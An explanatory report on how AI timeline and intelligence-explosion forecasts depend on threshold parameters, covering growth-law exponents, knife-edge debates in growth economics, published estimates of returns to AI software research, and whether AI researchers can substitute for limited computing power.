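# Which AI forecasts and risk arguments hinge on a threshold parameter?

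## What makes a conclusion depend on a knife-edge?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often come from small mathematical models. Some estimate timelines, meaning when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Others describe takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves once it can do most of the work of improving itself. A few weigh the gains from faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Several of these models have a threshold parameter, an input with a critical value above which the model gives a different kind of answer than below it. This is a problem when nobody can measure the input well enough to tell which side of the critical value it is on.

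The plainest case is a growth law with a single exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that grows, such as the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p sets the feedback, which is how much a larger A speeds up its own growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A gains the same amount every year. With p = 1, doubling A doubles how fast it grows, which produces exponential growth, as in compound interest.

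If k = 1 and A starts at 1, then by time 10 A has grown to 1,024 with p = 0.9 and to about 22,000 with p = 1. With p = 1.1, A becomes infinite at time 10.

For any p other than 1, the solution is A = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)). At p = 0.9 and time 10, the bracket equals 2 and the power is 10, so A is 1,024. At p = 1.1, the bracket is 1 − 0.1t and the power is −10, so A grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero at time 10. Each doubling of A takes about 7 percent longer than the one before at p = 0.9, and about 7 percent less time at p = 1.1. In the second case, infinitely many shrinking intervals add up to exactly 10 units, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. For any p above 1, A becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1).

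Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats it as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before that date. The equation could still describe a long period of growth before then.

### Sensitivity, thresholds and strict knife-edges

A model can be very sensitive to an input without having a threshold in it. At time 5, the same three exponents give A values of about 58, 148 and 1,024. Exponents in between give values in between, so a better measurement of p gives a better forecast. Even at time 10, A doesn't become infinite as soon as p exceeds 1. At p = 1.05, it is about a million.

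Whether A ever reaches infinity is a different question, and its threshold is p = 1. A reaches infinity for every p above 1 and for no p at or below 1, although at p = 1.001 it doesn't get there until time 1,000. Mathematicians call it a bifurcation when a small change in a parameter alters the type of behaviour. *Growth Dynamics and Returns to Scale* (Antinolfi, Keister and Shell, 2001) applies bifurcation analysis to a model of economic growth, with returns to scale as the parameter.

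A conclusion depends on a knife-edge when it flips at a parameter value inside the credible range. Suppose growth explodes if a parameter p exceeds 1. If the evidence only places p between 0.8 and 1.1, any unqualified statement about whether growth explodes is a knife-edge conclusion. The threshold does no harm when the evidence puts p well clear of it, for example between 0.85 and 0.95.

Economists mostly use "knife-edge" more strictly, for a result that holds only at one exact value. In the growth law, steady exponential growth is such a result because it requires p to be exactly 1. Growth explodes at any p above 1 and slows down at any p below 1. So the economists' usual objection, that the parameter is very unlikely to take the exact value required, doesn't apply to most AI forecasts. The problem for those forecasts can be that values on both sides of the threshold are plausible and the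 data cannot show which side is correct.

### How the term entered growth economics

Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, introduced the term "knife-edge" to growth theory as a criticism of a model he attributed to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In his version of their model, each unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour, and neither can replace the other. Suppose people save 12 percent of output, and a unit of yearly output takes 4 units of capital. The capital stock then grows by 12/4 = 3 percent a year. If the labour force also grows by 3 percent, the number of machines keeps pace with the number of workers. If it grows by 3.1 percent, some workers have no machine, and their share keeps rising. If it grows by 2.9 percent, some machines end up idle. Steady growth with everyone employed therefore requires the two rates to be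 exactly equal, but nothing in the model makes them equal, because one is set by household saving and the other by population.

Solow traced the knife-edge to the assumption of fixed proportions. "A 'crucial' assumption is one on which the conclusions do depend sensitively", he wrote, and he thought such an assumption should be reasonably realistic. He let firms substitute capital for labour instead. If the labour force then outgrows the capital stock, each worker has less capital, but each unit of capital yields more output. Saving out of that output makes the capital stock grow faster until it catches up. In the standard cases the economy settles into balanced growth whatever the growth rate of the labour force. Solow removed the knife-edge by changing the shape of the production function, with no better figures for saving or population than anyone else had.

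Solow later recalled that he also distrusted these models because a visitor from Mars who had read them would have expected capitalism to have collapsed long ago. The models may not really have been Harrod's. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) argue in *Solow's Harrod* that Harrod's 1939 essay dealt with medium-run instability and had no production function of Solow's kind, let alone one with fixed proportions. In a 1970 reply quoted in HET Website's *The Harrod-Domar Model*, Harrod himself hoped to "hear no more" of the knife-edge that carried his name.

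The complaint returned in the 1990s, this time about newer models in which growth comes from research. Paul Romer and others had in effect assumed that dA/dt = δLA^φ, where A is the stock of ideas, L the number of researchers, δ a constant, and φ exactly 1. If φ is 1, a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence contradicted this prediction. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, reports that the number of researchers in five large economies rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while American income per person kept growing at roughly the 1.8 percent a year it had averaged since 1870.

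Jones (1998), in *Growth*, makes a separate objection to the exact exponent. With φ below 1 and a population that grows at rate n, ideas in the long run grow at n/(1 − φ). If the population grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent at φ = 0.5 and 10 percent at φ = 0.9. At φ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and any population growth makes economic growth explode. Solow wrote in 1994, about an older family of models that also required an exact value, that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to count on such luck (quoted in Dalgaard and Kreiner 2003, *Endogenous Growth*).

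Whether φ is exactly 1 matters less in practice than the formula suggests. Jones acknowledges that the economics of φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 cannot be very different. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and the stock of ideas initially grows by 2 percent a year. If φ = 1, growth stays at 2 percent forever. If φ = 0.95, it slows to 1.8 percent after a century. The exact value does determine whether a subsidy that draws more people into research raises the growth rate permanently or only for a time, but that difference concerns the very long run, and a finance minister could reasonably ignore it.

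Jones also concedes that every model of sustained exponential growth needs an exact condition somewhere, including the older models whose defenders often made this criticism. Growiec (2010) generalises the point and attributes the need for an exact condition to the assumption of exponential growth itself. An exact value is tolerable, though, if there is a reason for it. Jones suggests there is one for population. Other things equal, twice as many people have twice as many children, so an exponent of 1 is the natural guess. He finds no comparable argument for ideas.

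### Thresholds that move with the formula

Dalgaard and Kreiner defended the criticised models by arguing that the knife-edge at φ = 1 comes from the choice of formula. A power such as A^φ is one convenient way to describe how existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. They show that growth without a growing population requires only that the growth rate of knowledge t
end towards some positive constant as knowledge accumulates. Returns to knowledge may rise or fall along the way.

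Dalgaard and Kreiner's worked example has two inputs, researchers and existing knowledge, with an elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, knowledge keeps growing exponentially even with a constant population. If σ is below 1, exponential growth eventually stops unless the population keeps expanding. This answers the objection that the theory needs a parameter to take one exact value, since σ only has to be above 1. But it doesn't help with forecasting, because Dalgaard and Kreiner see little hope of ever estimating σ from data.

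*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws a related distinction for AI between superexponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, and singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Under the A^p growth law, all superexponential growth is singular. If A log A replaces A^p, growth is still superexponential and A outgrows every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. For a general law dA/dt = f(A) with f positive, growth is singular if the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity, which is the total time A takes to reach infinity, is finite.

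The paper acknowledges that the gap between the two is narrow for equations like these. The gap becomes wide once each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Either way, an estimate of p near present levels of A settles the long-run question only if we assume that the power law holds at all higher levels of A.

### From research to the growth exponent

An exponent for AI has to come from somewhere, and much recent work gets it from a version of Jones's research equation:

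dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, roughly how much useful work a given stock of chips can do. L is the amount of research labour and δ again a constant. The parameter λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any moment; at λ = 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given research team can achieve by about 29 percent. (Jones's φ is 1 − β.)

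With a fixed human workforce the growth exponent is just 1 − β, or 0.5 in this example, which is well short of exponential. Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computing power C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Put that into the research equation and it becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the same growth law, with p = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent because better software now also means more researchers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and growth changes from slower than exponential to singular. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by better software while hardware stays fixed.

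The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β or, equivalently for positive β, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. If doubling the input more than doubles efficiency, the AI workforce grows by more than it took to produce the improvement, and the next round starts from a stronger position. The table uses β = 0.5 and δC^λ = 1 throughout, with A starting at 1.

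| λ | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 22,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | infinite |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sorts the possibilities into "foom" if r, the returns to software R&D, is above 1 and "fizzle" if it is below. A footnote reasonably sets aside the exactly balanced case as "knife-edged", using the term in its strict sense. The conclusion is also knife-edged in a looser sense that matters more, because it depends on which side of 1 r falls, and published estimates fall on both sides. Epoch AI also warns that the derivation treats thinking as the only input to research. If software progress also needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, the simple model overstates the chance of an explosion.

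The letter r has different meanings in the original papers. Epoch AI uses it for the ratio λ/β, as this report does, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse and the mistake is hard to notice. Confusing them never puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold, but it gives the wrong distance from it. In the example above, someone who takes a ratio of 1.2 for an exponent of 1.2 will expect the infinity at time 5 instead of time 10.

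The conversion is p = 1 + β(r − 1), so the ratio r alone does not determine the speed either. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2 but p is only 1.05, and it takes twice as long to reach infinity from the same initial growth rate.

What A measures also matters. Many models track effective compute, physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so ten times the chips with software three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. Timeline models often use the time horizon, defined by the evaluation organisation METR as the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. If one measure becomes infinite, another need not. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's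 benchmark, and a system could achieve that and still lack abilities the benchmark leaves out.

### Four questions to ask of a model

Four questions bring out how far a model's conclusion depends on a threshold:

1. What flips? It might be whether growth ever reaches infinity, whether a date exists at all, or which of two policies comes out ahead.
2. At what value of the parameter does it flip?
3. Where do the estimates of the parameter lie relative to that value, once their errors are included?
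4. Does the flip change anything within a stated period, such as the next ten years?

Reassuring results need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. A claim that AI progress will fizzle because r is 0.9 needs error bars on r, as does a claim that it will explode because r is 1.1.

Solow's version of the Harrod-Domar model shows why the last question is worth asking. In the model, workers stand idle if the labour force grows faster than a threshold equal to the saving rate divided by the capital needed per unit of output, and machines stand idle if it grows more slowly. The threshold is 3 percent in the example. An economist who knew labour-force growth and this threshold only to within half a percentage point could not say which side the economy was on, so the conclusion depends on a knife-edge. But being on the unemployment side of the threshold is not always catastrophic. If the labour force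 grows at 3.1 percent, starting from full employment, unemployment takes 50 years to reach about 5 percent. At 4 percent growth, it reaches about 39 percent in the same time.

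## Do returns to AI software research exceed one?

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1, meaning that doubling total research input more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. The argument for such an explosion is much older than any published estimate of r. These estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their error ranges include 1.

### From Good's argument to a measurable ratio

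In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. At most, his argument shows that each machine can build a better one. It gives no reason to expect the improvements to stay the same size or to arrive faster each time.

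Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing premise in Good's argument. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by almost 14,000. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, halving each time. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above the starting point.

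The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers gets infinitely many generations by a finite date only by assuming that each one also thinks twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Without the added speed, equal proportional gains at equal intervals produce only exponential growth. He also admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of that measure.

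Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how large the returns are when an AI reinvests its gains in improving itself. He illustrated the question with a nuclear chain reaction but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If every neutron had been released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

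Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle" in which extra thinking brings only logarithmic gains. If k is slightly above 1, AI becomes part of a world economy that keeps growing exponentially, though faster than before. If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, an AI pulls far ahead of everyone else. He expected the third, partly because the fossil record shows no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He conceded that this is hard to quantify.

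A threshold of 1 means something different for r than for k. A reactor with k below 1 levels off or dies down, and any fixed k above 1 gives exponential growth. In the research equation, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. In a "fizzle", where r is below 1 (say 0.8), software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Would a gradual takeoff need fine tuning?

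In an earlier blog post, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, progress should either peter out or accelerate into an explosion. Steady progress would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely. People usually accuse those who predict an explosion, rather than those who predict steady progress, of relying on a finely tuned assumption. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he allowed for a border region where an AI makes slow, steady progress, but said that it need not be wide.

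One commenter on the blog post objected that Yudkowsky could not call the middle course unlikely when he had just called the trajectory impossible to predict. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the "keyhole" in space that an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. Another commenter pointed out that the post's equation, dy/dt = my, has no keyhole because it gives exponential growth for every value of m.

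The second commenter is right about m, but the equation fixes the growth exponent at 1, the value Yudkowsky doubted. If the exponent can vary, strictly exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, but a gradual takeoff does not. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before at r = 0.8, and about 7 percent less time at r = 1.2. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time has only doubled at r = 0.8 and halved at r = 1.2. For an improvement of that size, the range of r that gives a gradual takeoff therefore extends at least from 0.8 to 1.2, and several published estimates fall inside it.

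People might also steer AI progress towards exponential growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares this with the response to COVID, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and dropped them as cases fell. Similarly, putting up barriers whenever AI progress felt too fast and removing them whenever it felt too slow could keep growth roughly exponential, even if returns did not happen to equal one.

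### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Their prediction requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that calls for extraordinary evidence. He objects that good ideas tend to become harder to find, and that energy, capital and physics limit computing. He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If programmers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't reduce the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

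Thorstad's most convincing criticism is of Chalmers's evidence. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who doesn't design computers. Thorstad replies that one observation from the start of a field, when the easy ideas are still available, tells us little about returns many rounds later. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad's warning about extrapolation has also held up. A famous 1960 model fitted accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite world population by 2026.

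The point about ideas becoming harder to find is weaker than it looks, because β already accounts for it. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

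Thorstad's own example also suggests that research productivity can fall steeply while returns stay well above the threshold. He cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which continued from 1971 to 2014 while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. Yet Davidson, in earlier work that Forethought reports, estimated r for computing hardware at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those estimates may be somewhat too high, but they would have to be several times too high for r to be below 1.

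Effort per improvement rises even in the toy explosion, so the relevant test is whether it rises by more than the AI workforce does. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) overlooks this. It holds that under an intelligence explosion each improvement should take less effort than the last, and treats AI companies' rising spending as a refutation.

There is less disagreement about physical limits. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, but thinks the limit is unlikely to lie just above human ability. Whether the gains in chess look linear depends on the measure, as Chalmers had warned. If every doubling of computing time adds the same number of rating points, a linear rise in rating corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because experiments need computing power that better software may not supply.

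### How to estimate r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all the research, so researchers estimate r from a period in which people did most of it. Write R for research input. In the research equation the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to R^λ A^(−β). If that growth rate is constant, R^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

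r = λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Two growth rates are therefore enough to estimate the returns. Forethought gives a very rough example covering algorithms of all kinds. For large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 4, which Forethought warns readers to treat with particular caution.

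Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made more careful estimates in 2024. Epoch AI's summary of their work relies most on the estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much playing strength it adds. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research input. This gave them a detailed record over time instead of two averages. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that r exceeds 1 in computer chess is about 13 percent.

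The other fields had no such record. For each, the researchers had a single average growth rate for efficiency, and they used the number of people publishing in the field as the research input. They started from a broad prior distribution for r and updated it on that one data point.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Use of computing time in play | 0.83 |
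| Linear programming | Solving optimisation problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Use of computing power in training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Use of training data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the estimates above 1 is significantly greater than 1. One data point is not enough to test whether the model fits, and the choice of prior must matter a good deal. Epoch AI also notes that the vision and reinforcement learning figures measure efficiency in training, whereas the simple model of a software explosion needs the efficiency of running AI systems. Even so, software looks very different from the American economy as a whole, for which the same researchers estimated an r of about 0.25.

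Ho and Parker Whitfill later extended the method to language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research. They counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning. The central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language all exceeded 1. Language had the highest estimate, and its entire 90 percent interval was above 1. But the intervals for the three fields were very wide and overlapped a good deal.

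### The same question with company data

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's spending and staff after late 2022. Computing power for the company grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, or 3.7 times, and staff at about 0.85, or 2.3 times. To combine the two they needed to know how much each contributes to research. In a competitive market a company should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59 percent. A fuller count that includes staff shares and leaves out non-research staff gives about 75 percent. They took the midpoint, 67 percent. With software efficiency growing at a rate of 1.1 a year, or threefold, the result is

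r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This puts r just below the threshold of 1, before any correction for a fixed stock of chips. Changing the weights hardly affects the result, since a computing share of 59 percent gives 0.99 and a share of 75 percent gives 0.93. The result depends much more on how fast software improves. At a growth rate of 1.1, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, and r would be exactly 1 if the doubling time were about ten days shorter, at 7.2 months.

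Nobody knows the doubling time that precisely. Forethought cites an Epoch analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 that found training efficiency doubling about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the same calculation gives values of r from 0.5 to 1.4. Forethought prefers a doubling time of about 6 months, which gives an r of 1.2, partly because the Epoch figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. So the company calculation doesn't show that returns are below 1.

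### Which way the errors push

The gap between company data and paper counts comes largely from the denominator of r, the growth of research input. Research at OpenAI grew very fast, but OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Computing power and staff have probably grown more slowly in universities than at the leading companies. If so, the company figures overstate the growth of total research input and understate r. If total input grew only 5 percent more slowly than the calculation assumes, r would reach 1. But if outside ideas fail at the scale of the largest models, they may contribute little, and the correction would then be small.

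Paper counts also have a spillover problem, which could bias estimates of r in either direction. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, commonly uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed that idea, but adding every vision paper would include a great deal of work that never helped language models. Counting the omitted research would raise r if that research grew more slowly than the research already counted, and lower r if it grew faster.

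Data on output are even scarcer. Except for chess, the studies have only an average rate of progress, not a series of measurements over time, and the formula for r assumes that this rate was constant. Under the research equation, software growth speeds up only when λ times the growth of inputs exceeds β times the growth of software, and r is then higher than the ratio of software growth to input growth. This ratio therefore understates r if progress accelerated when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and overstates r if progress has been slowing.

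The models also have no separate term for training data, so their measure of software progress includes some gains that come from people writing or selecting better examples. If AI systems couldn't do that work themselves, today's estimates of returns would be too high for a future in which AI does all the research. They may well be able to, for instance by checking and filtering examples, so the size of this error is unknown.

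Efficiency measures also leave out much of what makes new AI systems useful. Forethought argues that new capabilities have mattered more than more efficient versions of old ones, and that counting them could double r. Counting improvements made after training might double it again. With these two adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r rises to between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. The adjustments are judgements, and each changes r by more than most measured values differ from the threshold of 1.

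### Nine months or sixteen

Davidson has set out a similar chain of adjustments step by step, which makes it possible to see what each one does.

| Step | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training | 4 |
| Allow for less growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
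| Replace a 9-month doubling time with a 16-month one | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that diminish faster over time | 1.2 |

Davidson lowered the estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 by using OpenAI's measurement of progress in image recognition instead of Epoch's. Epoch found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI had found 16 months by measuring how much less computing power was needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson prefers OpenAI's figure for a software explosion because past researchers kept getting bigger computers and could pick the easy ideas that work only at each new scale, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, he multiplied 3 by 9/16.

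The reasoning is sensible, but in setting this factor Davidson attributes the whole gap between two studies to hardware growth, when the studies also cover different years (2012 to 2019 for OpenAI and 2012 to 2022 for Epoch). If this were the only adjustment to the original vision estimate, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, below the threshold. In Davidson's chain r stays above it because earlier steps had already more than doubled the estimate. His final range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, is a fair description of the evidence and implies a 58 percent chance that r exceeds 1.

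### Estimates from 2026

Work from 2026 has added more to the theory than to the data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Whitfill. With these values, r is about 1.39, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast at any moment, even though they would probably duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their separate estimates of λ and β are unrealistic, but hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable. Even if it is, the 76 percent figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about nine times the length of the first doubling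 instead of about four.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions whether one ratio is enough. It separates the returns from making AI cheaper to run from the returns from making it more capable, and in its model an explosion happens only if both exceed 1. An efficiency return of 1.4 and a capability return of 0.8 would therefore produce no explosion. Forethought and Davidson instead treat gains in capability as a bonus that multiplies the returns from efficiency. The measurements from chess, computer vision and company data cover only efficiency. If they showed convincingly that its returns were below 1, that would rule out an explosion in the 2026 model, but returns above 1 would still leave the capability condition to test.

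## Can more AI researchers make up for limited computing power?

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows, but the stock of chips they need for experiments does not. If extra researchers can't make up for the shortage of experiments, an r above 1 may not be enough.

### Two inputs to research

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity function:

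F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and F is the research input they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

Suppose the weights are equal, K stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. At σ = 2, research input rises to about 30. At σ = 1, where the function becomes K^γ L^(1 − γ), it rises to 10. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 1.98 and would stay below 2 however much labour was added.

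Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to AI by replacing labour alone with F in the research equation, which gives dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1 − β). They assumed that AI can do everything human researchers do. Labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency A, while K stays fixed.

| σ | Research input F as A grows | Condition for an explosion |
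|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | λ > β, or r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as A^(1 − γ) | (1 − γ)λ > β, or (1 − γ)r > 1 |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the labour term eventually dominates the computing term, so the earlier condition on r applies again. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F approaches γ^(1/ρ)K. Better software then adds almost nothing to research input, and growth can explode only if β is negative, which means ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

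So σ has a threshold of its own at 1, and below it even a high r does not produce an explosion.

### Two estimates from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year, and 11 of them come from DeepMind. They assumed that each company uses the cheapest mix of labour and computing power for the research it does, and that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Under those assumptions, when computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company should use σ percent more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is therefore the slope of a line relating computing power per employee to relative prices, after allowing for permanent differences between companies.

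When Whitfill and Wu defined K as raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means labour could easily replace computing power. But researchers may need to test their ideas at close to the size of the largest models, and these tests require more computing power as the models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore defined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. They then estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

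The two versions give opposite answers because the price of computing falls in one and rises in the other. In both, companies came to spend a larger share of their research money on computing. The first version uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell steeply relative to wages. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something that has become cheaper must be substituting towards it readily. The second uses the price of an experiment at the frontier. If the price per unit falls tenfold while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, that experiment costs ten times as much as before. If companies spend a larger share on computing despite that increase, they evidently can't do without it.

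A standard error measures the uncertainty in σ assuming the chosen version is correct. Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider errors that allow for mistakes in the data, 0.66 for the first version and 0.42 for the second, but the gap between the two estimates is still four times the larger error. Neither error includes the chance that K is the wrong quantity. Averaging the estimates doesn't help either, because someone who thinks the two versions equally likely would get a mean σ of about 1.2, which neither version supports.

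The data on research computing power are also very thin. Whitfill and Wu had no record of it over time, so they relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates of σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. The second version is especially vulnerable to such a change because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments, one of its two inputs, never changed.

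Later figures cast doubt on a constant ratio of one to three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the newer figures count the training of unreleased models as experimentation.

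Whitfill and Wu give a statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, adding training computing power as a control should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. This test is weaker than it looks because research computing power in their data is training computing power divided by three, so the control is also part of the regression's outcome variable. Adding it could change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were right. This overlap also explains some of the second version's very close fit.

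Their other checks slightly favour the second version, or at least show that the first is less stable. The raw-compute estimate falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different calculation of computing prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The frontier-experiment estimate stays between about −0.8 and 0.1 throughout. Both researchers helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their findings on substitution as inconclusive.

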